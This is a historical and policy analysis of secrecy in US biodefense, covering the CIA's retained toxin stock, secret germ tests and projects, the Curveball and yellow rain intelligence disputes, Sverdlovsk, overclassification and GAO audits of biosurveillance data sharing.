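In 1969, the National Security Council's staff studied whether the United States should give up germ weapons. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, could not recall telling the study group about the agency's stock, and testified that he would not normally have revealed a secret activity to such a group. The officials who drafted the policy therefore probably did not know about one of the stocks it would cover.

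On 14 February 1970 Nixon announced that the ban included toxins. Six days later the White House sent Helms a memorandum applying the ban to toxins however they were made. It was marked Secret, and at the time the White House wanted very few people in the CIA to see such papers. Helms thought he had passed it to Thomas Karamessines, his head of covert operations, and doubted that it went any further. Nathan Gordon, the chemist whose branch managed the project, never saw it. He learned of Nixon's policy from a newspaper editorial and then asked for copies of the press releases.

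Helms and Karamessines gave no written order. They testified that they had agreed with Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the technical division, to end the project and get rid of the materials. Karamessines remembered Gottlieb reporting that he had done so. Gordon testified that he never received an order to destroy anything. Gottlieb did not testify at these hearings, so the transcript does not show where the instruction stopped.

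Gordon had drafted a memorandum that would have given Helms the option of moving the stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore for up to $75,000 a year. By Gordon's account, Gottlieb rejected the idea, and Gordon went to Detrick to close the project. Some days later, someone from Detrick telephoned and offered to return the CIA's toxin before the Army destroyed the rest. Gordon discussed the offer with his project officer and a consultant, and they accepted. They expected 5 grams and received about 11, some of which apparently belonged to the Army. They did not tell their superiors or log the toxin in, and Gordon never took an inventory of the storeroom.

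In his statement, Colby gave a different order of events. He said the toxin had already arrived when Gordon told Detrick to destroy the CIA's materials, and that Gordon left the toxin out of the instruction. That would make the breach look more deliberate, but the surviving records are too sparse to show which version is right.

Gordon said in his defence that he and his colleagues had regarded the toxin as a chemical and thought the order applied only to the Defense Department. The Secret memorandum would have undermined the first argument, and Gordon conceded that he would probably have decided differently if he had seen it. But secrecy is only a partial excuse. Senator Walter Mondale pointed out that Nixon's public statement of 14 February, which Gordon had in front of him, already dealt with toxins made by chemical means. Nobody in Gordon's group asked a CIA lawyer what the order covered.

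The CIA discovered the toxin because its leaders kept asking staff to report questionable activities. In April 1975 an officer not directly associated with the project mentioned the work at Detrick, and searchers found the toxin on 20 May. Colby had not known the project's code name, but one of his officers remembered it. Nobody at the CIA could explain the labels on the cans, which prohibited use of the contents unless directed by "P600". A Defense Department official later suggested that "P600" was an account number.

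Colby told the senators that compartmentation was the strict application of need-to-know, and that it had reduced both the number of people who knew about the toxin project and the number of records they kept. He also admitted that some of the agency's compartmentation came more from bureaucratic habit than from a need for secrecy. In his view, the right controls had existed, but nobody had applied them. He first testified that officials had destroyed some records, then wrote to the committee to correct himself. The CIA had destroyed files on its drug experiments in January 1973, but he had no evidence that it had destroyed the toxin project's files, except possibly along with the drug files. Much of the missing paperwork had probably never existed.

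Helms said that "maybe human communication was at fault" and did not blame compartmentalization. He had a point, because everyone from Helms down to Gordon already knew about the project, and a short written order could have passed down the chain without anyone new learning of it. Compartmentalization does help to explain why the breach then lasted five years, because nobody outside Gordon's small group knew there was anything to check.

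James Leonard, the diplomat who led the American delegation that negotiated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, thought the order should have gone in writing, unclassified, to the people who held the material, and that officials should have certified their compliance. The order itself would have revealed little, because Nixon had already announced the policy to the world. Leonard also recalled that he and his colleagues had never thought about whether the CIA had such materials. The convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, took effect in March 1975, two months before the searchers opened the storeroom.

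Colby assured the senators that such breaches were very rare, but the committee could not easily check. According to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi in *Fortieth Anniversary*, the CIA designed its access rules to keep the investigators away from its most important records.

### Tests on people who had no need to know

The 1975 hearings also gave the public an early look at the open-air tests. Senator Gary Hart read from reports on two secret trials, one in the New York subway and the other in the drinking water of a federal building in Washington. The testers had not told the people in the building about the trial. Helms said he had never heard of either one.

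Fuller disclosure came in early 1977, after press reports about some of the tests. The U.S. Army finished a history of its biological programme that February so that Congress could judge the matter, and a Senate health subcommittee held hearings in the spring. The Army traced the tests to a 1948 report by a Pentagon committee chaired by Ira Baldwin, Detrick's former scientific director. The committee thought the country was especially vulnerable to sabotage with germs, and proposed using harmless organisms to find the weak points. Over the next two decades, government staff released bacteria and other materials in or near several cities, including San Francisco in 1950, believing these materials were safe. HistoryNet puts the number of secret tests at more than 200.

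*The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, a chapter by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji in an Army medical textbook, openly describes the tests, including a 1951 experiment in which Army researchers deliberately exposed a disproportionate number of Black people to a fungus to learn whether they were more susceptible to it. Doctors now know that some of the supposedly harmless organisms used in the tests can infect people, especially those with weak immune systems. Infections with one of them rose in the years after the tests in communities that the military had sprayed. The military called this a coincidence, but many civilian doctors disagreed. The question is hard to settle, partly because local doctors did not know at the time that there was anything to watch for. The family of a man who had died around the time of the San Francisco test sued the government and lost. The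 court held that the decision to spray was part of national defence planning and so could not be challenged in such a lawsuit.

The testers followed the need-to-know rule when they did not tell residents, because a subway passenger has no official task that requires the information. Under the rule, being at risk does not count as a need to know. City and state health officers had a stronger claim to the information, but the testers often did not tell them either.

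The tests also show how close defensive research can come to offensive research. In 1967 a CIA officer noted in an internal memorandum that the subway results could be used offensively. Colby believed the Pentagon had wanted to find weaknesses in American defences, but he did not think the intelligence officers who followed the work had been interested only in defence.

Disclosure in 1977 was incomplete. The Army's historians acknowledged that some detailed working papers no longer existed, and the Army still withheld passages of their history when it released a copy in 2009.

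### Three projects missing from the declarations

On 4 September 2001 the reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described in *The New York Times* three secret projects that officials said were defensive. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency set up a small production plant in Nevada with ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The plant made only harmless material. Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency plan to recreate a strain that Russian scientists had described and check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

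Officials from more than one agency argued over whether Clear Vision was legal, so people outside the project knew about it. But according to the reporters, some senior officials in the White House of Bill Clinton, under whom the work began, had not known about all of the projects. The reporters relied heavily on unnamed sources, and no committee later questioned the participants in public as Church's had. The evidence about who knew what is therefore much weaker than it is for the toxin.

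The legal argument was about the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty lets countries keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty's ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception, so some officials concluded that building a bomblet was forbidden whatever the reason. Others replied that the treaty bans equipment designed for hostile purposes, and that an incomplete model built to study a threat was not such equipment.

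None of the three projects appeared in the United States' annual declarations under the treaty. The members agreed in 1986 to exchange such information and in 1991 extended the exchange to national biodefense programmes. The commitment is political, with no penalty for omissions. Officials defended the secrecy by saying that publicity would show enemies where the country was weak. Compartmentalization may also have contributed to the omissions, since the officials who prepare a declaration can include only what they know about.

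Leonard had warned the Church committee that he expected the toxin affair to make other governments less willing to accept a simple American assurance of compliance. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. Officials told the *Times* that one important reason was the need to protect secret projects such as these. The government was asking other countries to trust declarations that omitted the work most likely to worry them.

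### The dispute over threat characterization

After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security founded the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick as a permanent home for this kind of work. One part of the center would help investigators trace the source of an attack. Another would do *threat characterization*, which is research, often in the laboratory, into how dangerous a possible weapon would be.

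The centre's research plan became public without a leak when its deputy director, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, presented it at a Defense Department workshop on pest management in February 2004. The plan alarmed Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, among others. In a later presentation, Leitenberg (2009) reproduced nine of the sixteen planned lines of research, several of which could just as easily have come from a weapons programme's plan.

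In 2004, *Biodefense crossing the line* argued that some of the planned work might amount to weapons development under another name, and that other countries would certainly see it that way. Leitenberg wrote it with two former insiders, Leonard and Richard Spertzel. Spertzel had worked at the Army's medical institute and then for the United Nations commission that searched for Iraq's weapons.

Jonathan Tucker, another arms control specialist, made a similar case that year in the Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment*. He feared a "biological security dilemma", in which one country's defensive research looks threatening to others, who respond with their own. He also warned that someone could steal the new pathogens and know-how or divert them to harmful uses. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the Army's medical institute was responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters,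 though a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, insiders are a real danger, including in the more open, medical half of biodefense.

James Petro and Seth Carus replied to this kind of criticism in *Biological threat characterization research* (2005). They pointed out that the analysts who assess biological threats often lack clear or timely information, and that advances in the life sciences keep adding to the list of possible attacks. No government can prepare for all of them. Petro and Carus welcomed Homeland Security's programme because they wanted experimental data to show which dangers were real, so that officials could decide where to spend biodefense money.

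This is a strong argument for doing some of the research. Preparing for an untested threat can waste money if the threat turns out to be impractical, and a country that has never checked its vaccine against a new strain may wrongly believe it is protected. But the objection about how the work looks from abroad still stands. *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* (2006) describes a wide grey area between banned offence and permitted defence. There, the legality of an experiment can depend on why a government is doing it, and foreign governments have little evidence of its purpose if they cannot see the work. A government that runs such a laboratory in secret would probably be suspicious if it found another country doing the same.

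The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because secrecy about a project's results is different from secrecy about its existence. There is a good case for hiding a result that shows how to defeat a vaccine. It is much harder to justify hiding the project from the lawyers and diplomats who have to vouch for it, and that kind of secrecy caused much of the damage in the earlier cases.

Homeland Security later set up an internal group to check the centre's projects against the treaty. The reviewers could see secret work, but they belonged to the department that was paying for it. Since 2010 the United States has published its annual treaty declarations, which list the centre and summarise its research. This makes it easier for outsiders to question what the government has declared, but they still could not tell if it had left out a project like Bacchus.

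## What inquiries into intelligence failures found about biological threats

Governments learn about foreign biological weapons partly from informants, whose identities they hide even from most people with clearances. Inquiries into intelligence failures are useful because investigators could read the secret files and compare what each agency knew.

### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, the American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied largely on a claim that Iraq was making germs in mobile factories. After the invasion of March 2003, American-led investigators found no such factories and concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

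In February 2004, President George W. Bush set up a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong with pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 the commission told him that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about those weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported.

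The story of the mobile factories came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. The WMD Commission, often called the Silberman-Robb inquiry, traced his account through several agencies. A foreign intelligence service, which the commission did not publicly name, interviewed him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). That service sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, then used them in assessments for policymakers.

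The table shows what the main participants had to go on before the war.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign service | Direct access to Curveball | Confirmation of his account |
| Defense HUMINT Service | Results of the foreign service's interviews | Access to him, or any attempt of its own to vet him |
| CIA weapons analysts | The reports, satellite images, and messages about his behaviour | Access to him |
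| CIA officers who dealt with the foreign service | A private warning that he might be a fabricator | For a long time, a clear idea of how much depended on him |
| Analysts at other agencies | The reports | The messages about his behaviour |
| Colin Powell, the Secretary of State | The agencies' assessments | The doubts about him |

The foreign service refused to let Americans question Curveball, saying that he would not speak to them and knew no English. Defense HUMINT officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the analysts to decide whether he was believable. The analysts could check whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, and they thought it was, but an engineer making the story up could have passed the same test.

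One American met Curveball in May 2000, to look for medical signs of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. The results were inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. By early 2001 the foreign intelligence service handling him was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. The CIA's analysts heard about this because one of them got on well with the officers who received the messages. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service said it was inclined to believe much of his account but considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators.

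Satellite images also cast doubt on Curveball's account, showing a wall across the route that the mobile factories supposedly took in and out of one site. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They could have explained away almost any conflicting image this way, so the images were no longer a test of his account.

In the October estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Two of the other sources had supplied only one report each. A third, an informant linked to an Iraqi exile group, was already known to be a fabricator. The Defense HUMINT Service had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, and readers could not always identify a report's source. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended meetings to prepare Powell's speech to the United Nations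 but did not realise that some of the material came from him.

For a while, some of the people who most distrusted Curveball didn't know how important he was. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing things, but that the service would deny this if asked officially. The division chief told the commission that he passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other good sources.

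On 19 December an aide to the CIA's deputy director brought the two sides together. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, and a WINPAC analyst argued that his account was detailed and accurate. The aide knew how much depended on the answer, and he deferred to the analyst. Compartments can't explain that decision, because he had heard both arguments.

His summary of the meeting included a claim that American contractors had copied the factory design and that "it works". Leitenberg questioned this claim in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he eventually concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings.

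Powell presented the claims about mobile factories to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The WMD Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told him about the doubts. The division chief said he had warned the director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy, but neither remembered a warning. The commission thought that the deputy had probably heard something, but that the criticism had become milder as people passed it up the hierarchy and put it in writing.

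The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. By then investigators had learned that he had lost his job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The agency withdrew his reports that May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, some analysts who argued after the war that the CIA should admit it had been fooled were pushed out of their jobs.

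The commission blamed the analysts' assumptions more than the handling of Curveball. In 1995 Iraq had admitted to a much larger pre-war programme than the agencies had estimated. Analysts were determined not to miss one again, which contributed to their overestimate in 2002.

Post-mortems, like the hearings on exposed programmes, start from a known mistake. The commission could establish who received which message, but not how often the CIA gets similar warnings about sources who turn out to be right. Some reliable informants presumably also drink too much, and an agency that dropped every difficult source would miss real programmes.

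### Yellow rain

Outside scientists could not examine Curveball's claims before the war. Twenty years earlier, they could test a different accusation because it came with physical samples.

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia of attacking people with trichothecenes, poisons that certain fungi make. Refugees had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft and handed in leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota had reported finding the toxins. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the government scientist who wrote up the results protested that publishing them would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed the tests, but that a senior State Department official overruled her.

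Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, describe how scientists discredited the case. Both took part in the dispute, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had campaigned against germ weapons in the 1960s. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added pollen to help the poison stay in people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots contained the same mixture. Thomas Seeley, who studied honeybees at Yale, recognised the spots from their description as bee droppings. In 1984 he and Meselson went to Thailand with a local bee expert and saw wild bees, flying too high to be easily visible, cover an acre or more with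 yellow spots.

A Chinese journal had described the same thing in 1977 and reported that some villagers thought the droppings were poison from aircraft. Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

The laboratory evidence was also weak. The US Army's own laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and Porton found none in about 70 environmental and medical samples. The Minnesota laboratory had previously worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins, so it may have contaminated its samples.

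The government kept secret some of the best evidence against the accusation. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments spent three years in Thailand checking refugees' stories. One man who had claimed to see an attack "with his own eyes" admitted that he had heard about it from others. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information about Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government never acknowledged this publicly, though it could have published the finding without naming any refugee. Meselson and Robinson learned of the finding only from declassified telegrams.

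Some researchers still think there were attacks. For *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain*, Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 declassified pages and interviewed 48 people. They concluded that someone had used chemical or toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, though they could not identify the agent or prove the case. They point out that bee droppings don't explain the reported illnesses, the reported attacks with substances of other colours, or the reports from Afghanistan. Rebecca Katz was a consultant to the State Department's biological weapons office.

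Much of the disagreement is about which interviews to trust. Katz and Singer prefer the evidence from before 1983, because refugees later learned that claiming to be victims could help them. Meselson and Robinson trust the later interviews more, because earlier interviewers had spoken only to self-described witnesses and had asked them leading questions. Katz and Singer scored each body of evidence on its reliability and on how well it fitted each explanation, which makes their reasoning easier to follow, but the scores are still their own judgments.

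The two pairs also contradict each other on the blood and urine tests. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military report in which 24 of 146 people listed as controls tested positive, which would make the tests almost useless as evidence. Katz and Singer report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and every control was negative. The two groups of 146 may be largely the same people under different labels, but the samples no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the tests.

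Haig's specific charge looks wrong, though it is harder to rule out that some other chemical injured some of the refugees. Katz and Singer complain that the government held back much of its evidence for decades, and Meselson and Robinson also want wider expert review of such accusations. The two sides at least agree that secrecy made the dispute worse.

### Sverdlovsk

Meselson was wrong for years about another Soviet case, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected an accident at a military site called Compound 19, partly because satellite images showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around it.

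*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collected the declassified reports. The CIA showed Meselson its evidence and asked for his opinion. He doubted the accident theory, partly because much of the evidence was second-hand and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. Soviet officials would not let investigators visit. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented autopsy data at meetings Meselson had arranged in the United States, and he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

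In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and Meselson took a team to the city. Pathologists showed them tissue slides with clear signs that the victims had inhaled the germs. The team then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

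The fieldwork confirmed the agencies' main suspicion but corrected one detail. Inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make someone ill. Because the outbreak had lasted nearly two months, American analysts had assumed that the later victims ate infected meat. Estimates of how much anthrax escaped still differ. Meselson's team estimated a gram at most, which could have come from defensive research, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds.

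In 1980 Meselson could read the CIA's secret reports, but they did not help him much because he had little way to test them. He changed his mind when he could examine tissue and talk to families. In the yellow rain case, too, the most useful evidence was material that outsiders could examine under a microscope.

The Soviet programme was even larger than the American government had alleged. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of it, defected and described its scale. The Soviets had moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and the United States did not learn the full extent of that plant until an American team visited in 1995. Alibek's case shows that defectors can be useful sources, despite what happened with Curveball. American officials could question Alibek themselves and use later visits to check the wider picture.

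### The case for protecting sources

Shortly before Powell's speech, CIA officers warned that if Curveball's identity came out, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. He was lying about the factories, but an honest informant's family would have faced the same danger. The foreign service had agreed to public use of his information on condition that the Americans protected him. If the Americans had broken that promise, that service and others that heard about it would have had good reason to share less in future. The WMD Commission accepted that pressing harder for access to him would have damaged the relationship, but thought it would still have been worthwhile.

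An adversary can also learn from disclosures what to hide. Iraq had concealed parts of its weapons programme from inspectors in the early 1990s, and a government that knows which building a satellite has photographed can move the work elsewhere. One success the commission praised was American and British spies' infiltration of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear equipment. A leak could have ended that operation and perhaps killed the people involved.

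The commission feared that biotechnology would soon put powerful weapons within reach of small groups, which is a further reason for caution. Someone with a nuclear weapon design still needs scarce material to build the weapon, but an official explanation of which biological methods work could itself be dangerous, and it cannot be retracted once it is public.

The case for secrecy is probably stronger than the public record suggests, because when secrecy keeps an informant alive, there is usually no inquiry or published report. But most of that case concerns names, methods and technical details. The CIA could have told Powell that no American had been able to vet his main source, and still kept the source's identity secret.

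### Too many secrets

*Overclassification* means giving information more secrecy than the rules or the likely harm justify. Nobody has measured it well. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 2001 attacks, thought that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Both figures were impressions. *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification* (Aftergood, 2006) gives official counts of 15.6 million classification actions in 2004 and 14.2 million in 2005, but those totals don't show how many were mistakes.

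Incentives favor overclassifying documents as strongly as they favor withholding them. The 9/11 Commission noted that officials risked criminal, civil and workplace penalties for sharing information improperly, while nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassification. Agencies can punish improper classification too, but leaks cause scandals much more often than unnecessary Secret markings do.

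Recent oversight reports describe much the same problem. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers a review of nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Eight did not fully comply with the rules. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide, who will often choose a higher classification to be safe. The office called overclassification a longstanding, systemic problem that puts national security at risk.

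The Public Interest Declassification Board made reducing overclassification a priority for 2025, and its members argued at a public event that November that overclassification slows intelligence sharing. In May 2026 the board was still asking for the release of 17 interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission, which Thomas Kean chaired. The government had kept the transcripts secret for more than two decades, against the commission's wishes.

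None of these figures is specific to biology. The closest thing to direct evidence is *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, the chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report that covers biological weapons. The commissioners had to omit most of their section on collecting biological intelligence from the public version. One omitted passage explained how agencies could have learned a good deal about al-Qaeda's biological programme from public or government sources. There may be a good reason not to identify those sources, but readers outside government cannot judge whether there is.

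### What the commission wanted from biologists

The commission thought biological weapons were the mass-casualty threat the intelligence agencies were least prepared for. An analyst studying a foreign nuclear programme could consult thousands of Americans who worked on nuclear weapons or reactors, but the American germ weapons programme had ended 35 years earlier. Some of the agencies' scientists had not published research for more than a decade.

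The commissioners proposed a paid advisory group of leading life scientists, modeled on JASON. JASON is a group of eminent scientists, originally mostly physicists, who receive secret briefings and write studies for the government. The commissioners also proposed a part-time scheme for biologists and health professionals to review intelligence analysis, fellowships for unclassified research, and scholarships for graduate students who would then work in intelligence.

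More biologists would probably have improved the analysis, but they might not have caught Curveball, whose technical story was plausible. An agency also cannot always predict which expertise it will need. In 1981, for example, nobody would have thought to give a honeybee specialist a security clearance. In such cases, showing a sample or an unclassified question to many scientists may work better than sharing everything with a few. The DIA already had a small project, Bio-Chem 2020, that discussed new biological dangers with outside experts, mostly at the unclassified or Secret level. A White House official praised the project but called it a "cottage program".

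The commission also reported that a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's vaccine research, complained that the intelligence it received was poor and that it had no organised way to receive or assess it. This made it harder to decide which vaccines to work on. Yet the official was reluctant when told that NIH could study public sources itself to identify the most likely threats. The commissioners recommended a joint working group of intelligence and biodefense agencies, and thought the two cultures differed so much that their staff needed to share a campus.

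## What auditors found about information sharing among biodefense agencies

The 2005 complaint about poor intelligence came from one NIH official and concerned one agency. Since then, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has asked officials across the government how they share information about biological threats. Much of this work concerns the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC). Congress created the centre within the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 to detect outbreaks and attacks sooner by combining other agencies' data on human, animal and plant disease, food and the environment.

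The National Biosurveillance Integration Center's strategic plan (2012) called for combining classified information with public and private sources. In practice, the center has relied mostly on news reports and public websites because few agencies gave it their raw data. Secrecy was less of a reason for this lack of sharing than one might expect from the failures over Iraq.

### Six audits

GAO examined NBIC three times, in *Biosurveillance* (2009), *Biosurveillance* (2015) and *Biodefense* (2023). GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) studied how five departments and agencies learn about biological threats. In 2020 GAO reviewed the National Biodefense Strategy, which the White House had issued in 2018 to make agencies plan together. A 2021 audit, which HSToday summarised, looked at joint plans and exercises.

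| Audit | Evidence | Main finding on sharing | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, NBIC | Documents, and interviews at 11 partner agencies | NBIC lacked data from the earliest stage of outbreaks, and only 2 agencies had lent it staff | Two, on a strategy for working together; GAO considered both met by 2015 |
| 2015, NBIC | Interviews with 19 agencies and a survey that all 19 answered | Only 5 gave NBIC raw data | None |
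| 2017, threat awareness | Documents, and interviews at Homeland Security, Defense, HHS, Agriculture and the EPA | Many working groups, but no joint assessment of all biological threats | None |
| 2020, national strategy | The strategy and the agencies' plans for it | No clear process for making joint decisions | Four, to HHS |
| 2021, exercises | Response plans and 74 joint exercises held from 2009 to 2019 | Agencies did not routinely look for patterns in the results together | Sixteen |
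| 2023, NBIC | Documents, and interviews at 12 agencies and two associations of health officials | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still could not pass on state data | One, on measuring performance; Homeland Security accepted it |

Whether an agency has carried out GAO's recommendations is a poor guide to how well it shares information. GAO considered its 2009 recommendations met because NBIC had written a strategic plan and surveyed its partners, but in 2015 GAO found many of the same problems. In 2023, GAO recommended clearer targets and deadlines, which would help NBIC judge its progress but would not require any other agency to send it data.

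### Why agencies held data back

In 2015, agencies most often gave legal reasons for not sharing data. CDC gets much of its data from states under agreements that limit who else may see them. It may share totals that protect patients' privacy, but officials said that removing identifying details could take so long that the data were no longer useful. The Food and Drug Administration could not share some data on contaminated food and drugs because companies had supplied the data in confidence. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, cited medical privacy law.

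These limits resemble need-to-know, except that a data agreement can shut out even an official who has a clearance and whose task plainly requires the information. Some of the legal obstacles could be overcome. NBIC and the VA made a data-sharing arrangement in 2015, and since June 2017 some NBIC analysts have been able to see combined medical data with the patients' identities removed. CDC officials told GAO that they couldn't do the same with their raw data because they would have to renegotiate with each state.

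Other agencies could have shared more but didn't want to. One told GAO that releasing some of its data too widely might harm farm trade or make the public doubt that food was safe. The fear was reasonable, since five countries and the European Union restricted imports of American pigs after a virus that is especially deadly to piglets spread through U.S. herds in 2013. Another was wary of Homeland Security because of the department's police and security work, and worried that health data would end up with people who did not understand the context.

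Agencies had raised similar worries in the first audit. According to Security Management's *Biosurveillance Stays Stovepiped* (2010), they feared that NBIC would publish their data before they did, or use it in intelligence reports that contradicted their own analysis. Some said that in a major crisis they would send critical data straight to Homeland Security's main operations centre, so they were evidently able to share when they thought it mattered enough. But NBIC is meant to detect crises before anyone has recognised them, so a promise to share data during a crisis is of little use to it.

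Of these problems, this reluctance most resembles need-to-know, because whoever holds the information decides whether the recipient should have it and takes the blame if it spreads. But the data were not classified, and the agencies were protecting their own interests and reputations more than national security.

Overlapping jobs also discouraged sharing. Of the 11 agencies most involved in monitoring disease, 8 said NBIC's work did little or nothing to help them identify outbreaks. Most already got information directly from each other, and faster. Departments with smaller roles found NBIC more useful, partly because they had no staff to read everything themselves. An agency that gets nothing back from NBIC has little reason to spend money preparing data for it, even if the agency doesn't object to sharing.

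Some of the data did not exist. For example, water companies reported breaches of drinking water standards to the EPA once a quarter, so there was no daily record to share.

### Where classification comes in

Agencies rarely cited classification, missing clearances or a lack of secure rooms as reasons for keeping data from NBIC. One explanation is that most disease data are unclassified. Another is that GAO's auditors mostly questioned people outside the intelligence agencies. In 2015 they left the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) out of their survey because NBIC dealt with the intelligence agencies through Homeland Security's intelligence office. In 2017 they asked the five departments and agencies about their use of intelligence but did not approach the intelligence agencies directly. The audits therefore provide good evidence about the sharing of health and farm data,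 but only weak evidence about classified reports.

Classification is a secondary theme in the audits. Homeland Security's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment models how terrorists might attack and what would happen. After the National Academies criticised the assessment as hard to scrutinise, officials put its methods and data on a secure site, which GAO described as open to "those with access". The department's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick was also planning an electronic library of its research, with separate unclassified, Secret and Top Secret levels. Such a library helps cleared staff find reports they didn't know existed, although they can open only the ones their access allows.

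Security habits also affect unclassified work. NBIC prepares several versions of its reports and leaves sensitive information out of the ones for state and local officials. In 2023 it was sending reports abroad only to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, the United States' closest intelligence-sharing partners.

Congress has treated clearances and secure rooms as a general problem for the intelligence agencies. The intelligence law it passed in December (U.S. Congress, 2025) has sections on a common system for approving secure rooms, the cost of meeting the standards for them, and reforms for inactive clearances, but none is specific to biodefense.

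### One animal disease report

Suppose a state laboratory finds an unusual disease in pigs from two farms, and several workers on those farms fall ill. The audits show where agencies could fail to share this information.

Information about a disease might not leave the state that collects it. When GAO reviewed state and city disease monitoring in 2011, officials said that budgets limited hiring, travel and training, and that they had difficulty maintaining enough staff and adequate systems. Private companies hold many livestock health records, often in forms that are hard to combine. Reporting rules can also lag behind a disease. One piglet virus had been spreading for about a year before the Department of Agriculture made reporting compulsory in June 2014.

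If the laboratory does alert the Department of Agriculture, officials there may want to know whether wild animals nearby are dying too. The department tracks wildlife diseases that could affect livestock, but the U.S. Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, leads federal work on wildlife disease. In May 2023, GAO reported that incompatible databases and concerns about commercial data prevented the two agencies from combining their records. By November 2023, neither had acted on GAO's recommendations.

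During a disease outbreak in pigs, the Department of Agriculture may hesitate to send details to the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) for fear of trade restrictions. Its liaison at NBIC could help, since the liaison's tasks include getting NBIC specialised information on animal health. Only the departments of Agriculture, the Interior and Veterans Affairs had provided liaisons by 2023. NBIC might also learn about the outbreak from a local newspaper, because its software collects about 15,000 articles a day.

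Reports of the sick workers go from the state health department to CDC. NBIC cannot see CDC's raw data, so its analysts could not match the human cases against the animal ones in any detail. Officials at CDC and the Department of Agriculture may well be talking to each other anyway, in which case the government might still notice the connection even if NBIC missed it. In 2015, 10 of the 11 main disease-monitoring agencies said they already combined information from inside and outside their own fields.

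Any partner agency could ask NBIC to call a conference of federal experts if a case looked urgent. The White House had a separate process for senior officials. In 2015, 5 of the 19 agencies were unclear about the difference between the two, although GAO hadn't asked about it.

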